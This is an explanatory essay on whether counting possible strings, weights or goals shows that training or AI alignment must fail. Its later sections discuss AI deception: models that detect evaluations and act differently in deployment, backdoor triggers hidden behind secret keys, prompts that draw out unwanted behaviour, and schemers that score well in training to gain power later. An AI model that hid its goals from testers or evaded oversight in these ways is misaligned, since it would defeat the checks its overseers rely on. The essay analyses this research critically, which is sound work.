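The biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated the effect of selection with a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". It has 28 characters, each a capital letter or a space, so there are $27^{28}$, or about $10^{40}$, possible strings of that length. A computer that had typed ten million random strings per second since the universe began would have produced only about $4\times10^{24}$.

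Dawkins wrote a program that starts with a random string and copies it repeatedly with occasional errors. The program keeps the copy that most resembles a target string, then repeats the process with that copy. In three runs it reached the target after 43, 64 and 41 generations.

An even simpler search shows how much the partial matches contribute. It changes one character at a time and keeps a change if the number of correct characters goes up. Each position needs at most 26 changes, so the whole string needs at most 728. If the score measured only whether the whole string was correct, the search would need about $6\times10^{39}$ attempts on average, even though the number of possible strings would be the same.

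Dawkins pointed out that the example is misleading as a model of evolution because the program compares each string with a target it already contains. Natural selection has no distant target and favours only what helps an organism survive and reproduce now.

It could mislead about neural networks too. The equivalent program would compare a network's weights with a known set of good weights, but anyone who had those wouldn't need to train the network. Training instead compares the network's outputs with the right answers for the examples. It can make steady progress only if small changes towards a good weight setting improve those outputs. Gyges's comparison with evolution holds only where the target and the score meet this condition, however large the space is.

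### What a gradient step measures

Gradient descent computes the *gradient* of the error, a list of slopes with one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the error changes when that weight increases slightly and the others stay fixed.

A simple example is a network with one weight $w$ that outputs $wx$. For the input $x=2$, the right answer is 6, and the error is half the squared difference between the output and the right answer, $\tfrac12(2w-6)^2$. At $w=1$, the output is 2 and the error is 8. The slope is $2(2w-6)=-8$, so increasing $w$ reduces the error. Each training step subtracts 0.1 times the slope from $w$, so the first step raises $w$ to 1.8 and reduces the error to 2.88. The next step raises $w$ to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3, where the error is zero.

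For a network with weights $\theta$, a step based on $B$ examples is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta-\eta\,\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}\nabla\ell_j,$$

where $\nabla\ell_j$ is the gradient of the error on example $j$ and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Testing one random change to the weights gives a single number, whereas backpropagation calculates the slopes for all the weights together, at a cost only a few times that of running the network. A trillion weights therefore don't require a trillion separate trials per step.

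Gradient training needs slopes that differ from zero. A threshold unit's output usually stays the same when its weights change slightly, so its slopes are zero almost everywhere. Engineers can use units that respond more gradually, or a different rule for changing the weights, such as the hand rule for threshold units. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, found that a different rule efficiently solved a problem in which flat activation functions made gradients vanish.

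Gradients can also be large and still contain almost no information about which target the network should learn. This happens with parity, where a counting argument does show a serious obstacle to training.

### Parity and the missing signal

A parity function has a hidden subset of its $n$ input bits, and outputs 1 when the number of ones in that subset is odd. XOR is the parity of two bits. If the hidden subset of a three-bit input is the first and third positions, then 100 gives 1 and 101 gives 0. Each position is either in the subset or out of it, so there are $2^n$ parity functions. Small networks can compute all of them, and each has a short description because $n$ bits are enough to specify the subset.

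But any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs. Some position belongs to only one of the two subsets, and the inputs can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only there. Flipping that bit changes one function's answer and leaves the other's alone, so the functions agree on exactly one input in each pair. If a learner guesses a subset that is wrong about only one of 30 positions, it will get half the answers right, the same as a coin toss. In Dawkins's example, this would be like giving a string with 27 correct characters the same score as random typing.

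Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the gradient then hardly depends on the target. Write the two answers as +1 and −1, let $h$ be the hidden parity function and $f$ the network's output, and let $g_i$ be the rate at which the output changes with weight $i$. For half the squared error, the slope for that weight, averaged over all inputs, is

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-h)g_i] = \mathbb{E}[fg_i]-\mathbb{E}[hg_i].$$

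Only the last term depends on the target, and it measures how strongly $g_i$ correlates with $h$. A function can't correlate strongly with many functions that are uncorrelated with one another. For a set $\mathcal H$ of such targets, the squared correlations obey

$$\sum_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathbb{E}[hg_i]^2 \le \mathbb{E}[g_i^2].$$

Dividing by the number of targets and adding up over all the weights gives

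$$\text{variance of the gradient across targets} \le \frac{G^2}{|\mathcal H|} = \frac{G^2}{2^n},$$

where $G^2$ is the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output.

At $n=30$, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most $G/\sqrt{2^{30}}$, or about $3\times10^{-5}$ of the gradient's scale. Random variation between examples can easily hide a signal this weak. Averaging over $B$ examples reduces that variation only by a factor of $\sqrt B$, so reducing it to the size of the signal takes about $2^{30}$, or a billion, examples per step. This is as many examples as there are possible inputs, and the number doubles with each additional input bit.

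The bound applies to any differentiable network, so extra layers or weights don't remove the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested a network with a hidden layer of $10n$ ReLU units, which is wide enough to compute every parity function of $n$ bits. Its accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as $n$ grew, and at around 30 bits it did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

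### How far the parity result reaches

The obstacle to learning a parity function is finding the subset of bits it depends on. A designer who knows the subset can write the function as a short program or build it into the network.

Even an unknown parity function is easy to learn by other means. Each example gives an equation for whether the hidden subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of ones. With 30 bits that may or may not belong to the subset and 40 random examples, the elimination method taught in school for simultaneous equations finds the subset with a probability above 99.9%. So the count of $2^{30}$ targets limits methods that learn only from averaged gradients, but it doesn't make the problem unlearnable.

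The result doesn't rule out every method that uses gradients. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, point out that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues didn't prove that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, can't learn parity. The right algorithm can reconstruct the function from gradients on a list of random inputs. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, note that a formal impossibility proof by Wies and colleagues works only if the tiny errors in the gradient can follow an unfavourable pattern, not if they are ordinary rounding errors. These gaps in the theorem don't help an engineer who trains a standard network in the usual way and sees no progress at 30 bits.

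### When only a few bits matter

Parity is easier for gradient descent if the hidden subset is small. If three of 50 bits are relevant, there are 19,600 possible subsets instead of $2^{50}$. The same bound then allows a signal of up to 1/140 of the gradient's scale.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on such *sparse parities*, with up to 30 bits and between two and four relevant ones. The networks learned them within 100,000 steps, although for some settings only a fifth of the attempts succeeded. The number of steps grew roughly as $n$ raised to a multiple of $k$, where $n$ is the number of bits and $k$ is the number of relevant ones, which is close to the best possible for a broad class of methods that learn from noisy averages. On larger problems, the growth became steeper.

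For most of the training, accuracy usually stayed near 50%, then rose abruptly to 100%. Barak and colleagues give good evidence that this jump was not a blind search succeeding by chance. A blind search would sometimes succeed almost at once, yet none of a million runs did. A blind search would also speed up in proportion to the network's width, but in their experiments the benefit of widening the network levelled off.

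"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" uses a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1 to explain how training can make progress before the loss falls. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so the parity is the product of the $k$ relevant bits. The slope of the loss with respect to a bit's weight depends on how strongly the product of that bit and the parity correlates with whether the unit is active. If the bit is relevant, it appears twice in this product and cancels, which leaves $k-1$ bits. If it is irrelevant, the product has $k+1$ bits. The unit is active when most of its inputs are +1, and this correlates more strongly with products of fewer bits. The relevant bits therefore get larger slopes, even though a single unit can't compute the parity.

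For 51 bits, the slopes have these sizes:

| Relevant bits | Slope for a relevant bit | Slope for an irrelevant bit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 |

Going from two relevant bits to four makes the difference between the slopes about 51 times smaller, so detecting it takes about 2,600 times as many examples. These small differences can add up over repeated steps long before accuracy improves. Barak and colleagues tracked this buildup by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values.

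These results don't show how often practical tasks contain steps that resemble parity. The theorem gives engineers a reason to look for such steps, but it doesn't show that any particular task has them.

### Supplying the missing steps

Feedback on parts of a task can often make it learnable when training on the final answer alone fails. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this on small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down. The network saw $k$ images at a time and had to say whether the number of lines sloping a given way was even or odd. They trained one version only on the final answer and another on the slope in each image as well. When $k$ was large enough, the first version made no progress in 20,000 training steps, while the second did far better with 2,500.

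Kim and Suzuki prove a similar result for a small transformer that writes out intermediate results, a simple form of the *chain of thought* that language models produce when they reason in text. To find the parity of bits 1, 4, 6 and 7, the transformer can combine 1 with 4 and 6 with 7, then combine the two results. If 16 of 30 bits are relevant, there are about 145 million possible subsets of that size, but only 435 pairs of input bits that a first step could combine. The whole calculation takes 15 pairwise steps.

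When training scores every intermediate result and supplies the correct earlier ones at each step, the transformer can learn any parity of this kind in one gradient update. If it has to build on its own earlier results instead, the number of updates it needs grows only logarithmically, provided extra data let it check those results. Kim and Suzuki also made the task easier by fixing an activation function that turns the average of two bits into their parity, so the transformer has to learn only which positions to combine.

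To give intermediate feedback, a trainer must also already know which bits matter, a requirement the theorem doesn't account for. Such feedback is therefore no use for discovering an unknown parity, but the requirement is less of a problem for tasks where people can show their working. Kim and Suzuki cite experiments by Lightman and colleagues in which feedback on each step of a solution to a hard reasoning problem worked much better than feedback on the final answer.

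A *curriculum*, which presents easier examples first, can help without revealing any intermediate results. Suppose each of the 30 input bits has a 1 in 30 chance of being 1. Two parity functions that differ in one position agree whenever that bit is 0, which is about 97% of the time. Functions that differ in 15 positions agree on about 68% of inputs, and those that differ in all 30 agree on about 56%. With these inputs, each position the learner gets right improves its score. After it finds the subset, it can handle inputs with any number of ones. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can learn parities efficiently when the inputs have a favourable distribution. But a trainer can use this method only if they can choose the inputs or select suitable ones.

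Language models can also improve when a program rewards only correct final answers. A half-right solution gets no reward, but a model that sometimes succeeds still gets useful feedback. If it solves a problem on 10% of attempts, four attempts have a 34% chance of producing at least one success for training to reinforce. With a success rate of one in a billion, four attempts will almost never produce one. The language model that improved by training only 13 numbers could solve 76% of the word problems before that training, so it had plenty of successes to learn from.

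### Does partial success earn a better score?

An engineer can test a proposed target by checking whether a nearly correct solution scores better than a poor one. Suppose a network adds 4,817 and 2,096 but ignores the carries. It gets 6,803 instead of 6,913, so two of the four digits are right. Scoring each digit gives the network credit for those two, whereas scoring only the complete sum gives it the same score as any other wrong answer. A guess at a 256-bit encryption key that has 255 correct bits usually decrypts a message into gibberish, so the decrypted text doesn't show that the guess was close.

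Pre-training gives language models partial credit at nearly every token. If a model raises the probability of the correct next token from 1% to 2%, its penalty falls by one bit, even though it would still usually choose a different token. To argue that gradient training can't produce human-like conversation, a critic would need to identify some essential part of conversation for which partial success doesn't lower the penalty, and can't do that by counting possible conversations.

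The test isn't conclusive in either direction. A search can get stuck even if every step has improved its score. If partial success doesn't raise the score, a different algorithm or feedback on intermediate steps may still work. Accuracy can also be too coarse a measure, as it was for sparse parities, so engineers may have to look at the gradients.

The test also has to use the same score as training, and that score may not distinguish the wanted behaviour from an unwanted one. Arvan's two functions, for example, score the same before the set moment.

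## Whether unlimited inputs make guaranteed behaviour impossible

Training scores can't separate Arvan's two functions, so a designer who wants a guarantee about a model has to get it some other way. Arvan argues that there is no other way. In Scientific American, he summarises a proof that he published in the journal *AI & Society*. The argument has five steps:

1. People can give a language model unlimited prompts and put it in unlimited situations.
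2. Researchers can observe only a tiny part of these, whether they study the model's outputs or its inner workings.
3. For any finite set of observations, infinitely many misaligned functions fit as well as the aligned one.
4. Observations can't favour one function over another that fits them equally well.
5. So nobody can know which function the model has learned, and reliable alignment is impossible.

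Arvan calls the number of prompts "uncountably large", which is not literally true. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that reads up to a million tokens at a time can receive about $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ different prompts. Nobody could test that many, so the argument doesn't need the number to be infinite. It depends much more on step 4, which Arvan doesn't state separately.

Step 5 also conflates what a model is like with what people can know about it. A model might have learned the aligned function even if nobody could find out which function it had learned. The argument is therefore about whether alignment can be guaranteed, and it doesn't show that aligned models can't exist or that engineers can't build them.

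### Functions that change at a set moment

Arvan's untruthful function is a version of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. This evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

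Under Arvan's function, a model starts to lie at midnight on 1 January 2026. That date passed without any model gaining power over humanity, but the argument works just as well with a later date.

An obvious objection is that all learning from experience faces this puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* groups it with Descartes's demon, who could give people all their present experiences even if the world they perceive didn't exist. Every observation so far of a sound bridge also fits the hypothesis that it will carry traffic until next Tuesday and then collapse, so if step 4 is correct, nobody can rely on bridges.

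Step 4 would also defeat Arvan's own remedy. He proposes to manage AI systems as societies manage people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. Deterrence works only if past behaviour is some guide to how a system will respond, but a system that has always responded to deterrence could also be following a rule to ignore it after a set moment.

In practice, people get round the puzzle by preferring simple hypotheses. A defender of Arvan can reply that this preference has worked well for emeralds and bridges, but that training might leave a complicated function in a network. Arvan himself gives a more specific reason for suspicion, which doesn't apply to emeralds. He says that language models learn to reason strategically and can tell when someone is testing them, and that a model with misaligned goals would do best to hide those goals.

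That is a serious worry, but it turns the argument into a claim about what training produces. Contrary to step 4, evidence can count for or against such a claim. The experiments showing that networks favour simple functions are relevant, although they used small networks and did not involve strategic lying. An infinite number of rival functions can also be unlikely, even taken together. If the first has a probability of 0.5%, the next 0.25%, and so on, their total probability is 1%.

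If a network's weights stay fixed, the same input leads to the same output, or to the same probabilities of each output, whatever the date. The network can therefore change its behaviour on a particular date only if its input contains some sign of the date, such as a timestamp or a news story, and a tester can supply a false one. Arvan's other condition, real power over humanity, is harder to fake. He points out that researchers can only simulate control of critical infrastructure, and a model might detect the difference.

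### What tests of behaviour can establish

Tests can support a claim about how often a model fails without covering most of its inputs, because a model that fails often will rarely pass a long series of random tests. If a model passes all of about 4,600 random tests, a tester can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one input in 1,000, however many inputs are possible. But this doesn't rule out failures on particular inputs, and the result applies to real use only if the tests resemble the inputs the model will receive there.

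Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a result about models that can recognise tests. It has three assumptions: the evaluator sees behaviour in only finitely many situations, a model may respond to signs that it is in a test, and two possible models behave identically in every test but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test of behaviour can tell those two models apart. The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility.

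The same paper gives an example of how this could happen. An agent has to cross a grid that contains deadly lava. Guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. An agent could pass every test by taking the safe path when it sees guardrails, yet take a risky shortcut through the lava when it doesn't.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how different the two kinds of behaviour can be:

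$$V \le \sqrt{2I}.$$

Here $V$ is the largest difference between the probability of any set of actions in tests and its probability in use. $I$ is the information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), that the agent's observations carry about whether it is in a test. For the guardrails, $I$ is about 0.216 nats, so $V$ can be at most 0.66. The agent always takes the safe path in tests and takes the shortcut half the time in use, so $V$ is 0.5.

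Testers can apply this formula by removing the guardrails from half the test layouts. The guardrails then no longer carry any information about whether the agent is being tested, and its shortcuts appear in the tests. Keeping $V$ below 1% requires $I$ to be below 0.00005 nats. The limit applies to averages, though, so a model could still misbehave on one revealing input in a million.

Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one. So developers can deliberately produce such a model with standard training, but the experiment doesn't show how often standard training produces one by accident.

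### Safe settings with no volume

*The Alignment Trap* argues that engineers can't find a safe network, because the safe weight settings have *measure zero*. A set has measure zero if we can cover it with pieces whose total volume is as small as we like. A line drawn on a square has measure zero, and a point chosen at random from the square has zero probability of landing on it.

The paper claims to prove that every safe weight setting of any ReLU network has unsafe settings right beside it. It defines a safety margin $M(w)$ for each weight setting $w$ and calls the setting safe if $M(w)$ is at least some threshold $\varepsilon$. It also says that $M$ is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the weights changes the margin only slightly. It then argues that, from any safe setting, a small step in the right direction will always push the margin below the threshold.

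This works only for settings exactly at the threshold. If a setting has a margin of $2\varepsilon$, continuity guarantees that every setting close enough to it has a margin above $\varepsilon$, so it is surrounded by a ball of safe settings, which has positive volume. The proof has another gap, since finding an unsafe setting near every safe one wouldn't show that the safe settings have measure zero. For example, there are fractions arbitrarily close to every irrational number, but the fractions have measure zero and the irrationals do not.

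Small cases show that the claim is false in general. The threshold unit with two inputs outputs 0 on 00 whenever its constant $b$ is zero or less, which is true of half its weight space. An experiment in *The Alignment Trap* is also evidence against the claim, although the paper presents the result as support for the theorem. Of 50,000 randomly drawn linear policies, 0.372% had a hazard probability below 0.01. That is 186 safe policies, or about one in 269, whereas a set of measure zero would almost certainly have produced none.

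Some targets do have measure zero, such as the set of weights that satisfy an exact equation, but three practical facts weaken the inference that nobody can build them.

Engineers usually accept a small error. The number 3 has measure zero in the range from −10 to 10, but the numbers within 0.01 of it make up 0.1% of that range.

Computers also store weights with finite precision, so a network has only finitely many possible settings. Any finite set of points has measure zero, so the unsafe settings that a computer can store have measure zero, as the safe ones do. Having measure zero therefore can't explain why safe settings would be harder to reach.

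Training also follows the slope of the error instead of drawing settings at random. In the earlier example of a network with one weight, the error was zero only at $w=3$. Each training step multiplied the distance from 3 by 0.6, so 20 steps took the weight from 1 to within 0.0001 of 3. The same happens with a million weights if the slope for each one leads towards its target.

The second theorem in *The Alignment Trap* states that training paths almost never meet the safe set. It assumes that the set is thin and that a typical path doesn't meet thin sets, so the conclusion follows almost directly. A smooth curve drawn without regard to a point in space will almost certainly miss it. But training heads for the point if the error measure is lowest there, and the theorem gives no reason to think that safety can't have such a measure.

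### Proofs that cover infinitely many inputs

A proof can establish a behaviour on every input without anyone listing the inputs. Consider a network that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and computes

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1-h_2+1.5.$$

Suppose a designer needs $y$ to be at least 1 for every input. There are infinitely many inputs, but $h_1$ is never below 0 and $h_2$ is never above 1, so $y$ is never below 0.5. This bound is correct but too weak. Splitting each input's range in half gives four cases:

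| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ at least | $h_2$ at most | $y$ at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

These four calculations prove the property for every possible pair of inputs. They also refute step 2 of Arvan's argument as a general principle, because someone who reads the weights can learn about inputs that nobody has tried. But the method takes a lot of computation in large networks. Splitting the range of each of 100 inputs in half would give $2^{100}$ cases.

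Chip designers rely on proofs because they can't test every input. In 1994, Intel discovered that some Pentium processors made mistakes in division, and the recall cost it $475 million. Testing every pair of 64-bit numbers at a billion pairs per second would take about $10^{22}$ years, so Intel turned to proving mathematically that its circuits were correct.

Building a guarantee into a system is sometimes easier than proving it about a finished network. If the last step of a steering program limits every turn to five degrees, the car will never receive a command for a sharper one, whatever the network before that step has learned. Both methods need an exact rule, such as "turn by at most five degrees", and nobody has written one for "don't manipulate the user". Behaviour of that kind is hard to guarantee because it lacks an exact specification, which is a separate problem from the number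 of inputs.

### Why no checker works for every network

People often cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, as a reason why nobody can verify AI systems. The theorem applies to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. No checking program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

The halting problem rules out a checker that can tell, for every program, whether it is safe. For any harmless program $P$, we can write a new program that runs $P$ and then does something forbidden if $P$ stops. The new program is safe only if $P$ never stops. A checker that worked for every program could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

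The theorem doesn't rule out verifying a particular program. For example, anyone who reads a program that ignores its input and prints 0 can see that it will never print 1. Agarwal (2026) adds in *No Certificate for Alignment* that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have limited precision and can read only a limited amount of text. The relevant obstacle for these models is how long checking takes.

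*The Alignment Trap* gives one proof that a network's safety can be hard to check. The proof turns a logical formula with $m$ yes/no variables into a network that acts safely on exactly those inputs that make the formula true. The network is safe on all $2^m$ inputs only if the formula is always true, and nobody knows a fast way to decide that for every formula. But a designer may be able to avoid building networks that are hard to check.

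The proof also covers only error tolerances below $2^{-m}$, the error rate when one input is unsafe, so its range shrinks as systems become more complex. *The Alignment Trap* suggests that powerful systems need an error rate below one in a billion, because at 1,000 decisions per second even that rate would mean a failure every 11.6 days. It claims that the proof covers this requirement for any sufficiently complex system, but with 30 variables the limit, $2^{-30}$, is already slightly below one in a billion. With more variables, a tester could use about 4.6 billion random inputs to tell a perfectly safe network from one that exceeds the permitted error rate.

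Random tests are almost useless against someone who deliberately hides a failure. The same paper describes a network with a trigger that depends on a secret key. If the trigger is one particular string of 256 bits, a billion billion random tests have about one chance in $10^{59}$ of finding it. This is a strong reason not to trust a hostile supplier's network on the basis of its outputs.

Agarwal combines these limits into a trilemma. A checker is *sound* if it never certifies a misaligned system, *complete* if it never rejects an aligned one, and *tractable* if it runs in polynomial time. Agarwal argues that no checker can be all three when alignment concerns every possible input, but that any two are achievable together:

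| Property given up | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Exact solvers for networks with a limited range of inputs | Always right, but may take exponential time |
| Completeness | Bounds like those in the four-case proof | Every certificate is true, but some safe networks don't get one |
| Soundness | Approving every system | No safe system is rejected, but unsafe ones get through |

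The trilemma assumes that the networks are varied enough to include hard cases, and that for any finite set of inputs there is an aligned and a misaligned system that agree on all of them. Agarwal uses the hard cases to give a well-supported argument that a checker can't be sound, complete and fast all at once, given the usual belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

Agarwal presents a second proof as independent of the first, but it is weaker. It concerns a system that receives a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if $x>\theta$. The system counts as aligned if $\theta\le0.05$. Systems with $\theta=0.04$ and $\theta=0.06$ give different outputs only for inputs between those values, so a checker that tries no inputs in that range can't tell them apart.

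But a checker that can read $\theta$ only has to compare it with 0.05. Even without reading it, the checker could query $x=0.05$. An output of 1 means that $\theta$ is below 0.05, and an output of 0 means that it is 0.05 or more, so this one query settles every case except $\theta=0.05$. The proof assumes that a checker can only query inputs, although Agarwal defines it as receiving the system itself. The proof therefore limits testing from outside, as Santos-Grueiro's theorem does, but not verification that uses the weights.

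An experiment in the paper has the same problem. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A simple method of bounding the output certified this for up to 49% of the region but failed from 64% upwards, and for the whole region it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002. Agarwal attributes the gap to the second proof, but a better checker could close it. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. Within each piece the output changes at a constant rate, so its lowest value is at a corner. A program could check all the corners almost instantly, and either certify the whole region or find an input that gives an output below 0.5.

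Completeness is usually the easiest property for an engineer to give up, because the engineer needs only one good network that the checker accepts, even if it rejects many other good ones. Engineers can also train a network so that its bounds are easy to calculate. Agarwal considers exact methods practical for components of moderate size, such as embedded controllers, and notes that the certificate is useful only if the formal rule captures what people want. Large language models are far beyond that size, and the behaviours people most want from them lack formal rules.

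### Behaviour that some prompt can bring out

Wolf, Wies and colleagues use a different argument in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They prove, within a particular mathematical framework, that if a model has a non-zero probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt can bring it out, and that longer prompts can make it more probable. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it would then give no guarantee against a determined user.

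The framework treats a model as a mixture of components, some well behaved and some not. *Is Interpretability All We Need?* gives an informal version, in which a language model simulates many kinds of writer and fine-tuning changes how often each kind appears. As the model reads a prompt, the components more likely to produce that text gain influence over what comes next.

Suppose an unwanted component starts with a share $\alpha$ of the mixture, and a text is $R$ times as probable under that component as under the rest. After the model has read the text, the odds of the unwanted component are

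$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times R.$$

If $\alpha$ is one in a million and each sentence doubles the odds of the unwanted component, 20 sentences multiply those odds by about 1.05 million, which makes the component slightly more likely than not. Training that reduces $\alpha$ to one in a trillion only raises the number of sentences needed from 20 to 40.

This reasoning works with only two components and doesn't involve the number of possible prompts. It assumes that the text the model reads can shift influence from one component to another. A non-zero probability of misbehaviour isn't enough on its own. If a model misbehaved at random in one reply out of a million, regardless of the prompt, no prompt could make it misbehave more often.

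How closely real models resemble such mixtures is an empirical question. Training might change how a model responds to suspicious text, instead of only reducing $\alpha$, and a separate program could block unwanted outputs. Limiting the input length would also help. In the example with $\alpha$ at one in a million, a limit of ten sentences would keep the probability of the unwanted component at about one in 1,000.

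## Counting possible goals to predict what training produces

Arvan suspects that a strategic model with misaligned goals would hide them. That worry matters only if training produces such goals, and people often use another counting argument to claim that it will. The argument is that a highly capable system could pursue any of an enormous number of goals, and people could live well under very few of them, so a trained system will probably have a harmful one.

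The argument needs two premises. The first is that harmful goals vastly outnumber benign ones, which is true under most ways of counting. The second is that the chance of training producing a given kind of goal is roughly proportional to the number of goals of that kind. Most of the dispute is about the second premise.

### Possible minds and likely minds

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, pictures all human minds as a tiny dot in a vast space of possible minds. He reasons that, among the minds a trillion bits can describe, a claim that all of them do something has $2^{10^{12}}$ chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does has as many chances to be true. He concludes that people should resist generalising about all minds.

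This count supports the claim that hostile minds are possible, but not the claim that they are likely. Suppose a mind is friendly whenever 1,000 particular bits of its trillion-bit description have the right values. Then there are $2^{999{,}999{,}999{,}000}$ possible friendly minds, but only one in $2^{1000}$ possible minds is friendly. Someone who knew how to set those 1,000 bits would get a friendly mind every time, even though filling in the bits by tossing coins would almost certainly never produce one.

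The weaker claim, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. It is still useful against anyone who thinks a sufficiently intelligent machine must be kind. Gyges accepts it as roughly correct and also accepts that the 2008 post doesn't say anyone will draw minds at random.

Yudkowsky later wrote, in 2013, that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function (a rule for ranking outcomes) would do nothing people find worthwhile with the galaxy. Gyges objects to this, taking it as conclusive evidence that the case for doom depends on goals being drawn at random. But the statement only describes what would happen if an AI had a random goal, not whether training would produce one. The stronger claim that an AI's preferences will almost certainly conflict with ours "no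 matter how it was trained" does need a premise about training, and the size of mind space can't establish that premise.

### Systems that behave well to gain power

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) gives a more careful version of the argument. He considers only systems that pursue goals, understand that they are in training and perform well in it. A *schemer* is one that performs well in order to gain power later, for itself or other AIs.

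Suppose training rewards a system for collecting gold coins during an *episode*, the period over which training puts pressure on its behaviour. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as wanting gold coins, the reward itself, or round gold things if the only ones it meets in training are coins. A schemer could want as many paperclips, as many staples or as much happiness as possible over all future time, because with any of these goals it can reason that a good score now will protect the goal from modification and help it gain power later. So more goals lead to a good score with scheming than without it and, other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

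Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't put most weight on it. We can't infer where Bob had dinner from the fact that his neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, because he may prefer Mexican food. Training may likewise tend to produce one class of system even if that class has few members. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so without a specific reason to think training avoids them, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight.

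Carlsmith admits that the hazy counting argument is "not especially principled". He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans and trained with standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. If training picked each kind of goal in proportion to how many such goals are possible, the probability would be close to 100%, so even he thinks other considerations offset much of the counting argument.

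One of these is whether scheming works. Training might keep changing a schemer's goal even while the schemer plays along, or the schemer might never get enough power to make the wait worthwhile. In either case, wanting paperclips would not be a reason to score well, and the long list of goals would shrink.

Scheming also takes extra reasoning. Carlsmith imagines a network that performs 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If it needs ten of them to work out that it should cooperate with training, that is 0.1% of its computation. He then estimates how much less capacity a schemer could use by having a simpler goal. If 1% of a trillion-weight model's capacity represents 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up 0.0001% of the model. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, and that developers could increase this disadvantage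 by putting models under time pressure. These are toy figures, as he says, and a percentage of computation isn't directly comparable with a percentage of weights.

### The same count applied to addition

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. A network that works on new inputs has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that only memorises its training examples can give any output on other inputs. Far more functions fit the second description, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce a network that memorises.

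They apply this to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The network trained on 992 problems, which leaves

$$19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008} \approx 2.75\times10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

functions that get every training problem right. Belrose and Pope report that the share of these with more than 50% accuracy on the other problems is too small for standard software to compute. A rough bound is possible by hand. For $N$ remaining problems, there are at most $2^N$ ways to choose which ones the function gets right. If it gets at least half right, there are at most $19{,}999^{N/2}$ ways to answer the rest. The share is therefore at most $2^N/19{,}999^{N/2}$, which is less than one in $10^{184{,}000{,}000}$. Yet networks trained on this task do generalise to new problems.

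The space also contains networks that generalize badly. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data but fail on other data. Ordinary training found a network that scored 98.5% on new data. The bad networks lay close to it in weight space but scored below 53%, where guessing would give 50%.

The addition example refutes the premise that training picks functions in proportion to their number, but it is weaker evidence about scheming itself. An ordinary test exposes a memoriser, which gives wrong answers to new problems of the same kind, but not a schemer, whose strategy is to answer them correctly. Decades of good test scores therefore show that networks rarely just memorise, but not how often a sufficiently capable network would scheme.

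Belrose and Pope trace both counts to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should treat outcomes as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for the faces of a die because dice are designed to land on each face equally often. If we apply it to the angles at which a die can come to rest, it predicts that dice will often balance on a corner. They think the hazy argument relies on the same rule, since people once found a hazy argument for memorisation just as persuasive.

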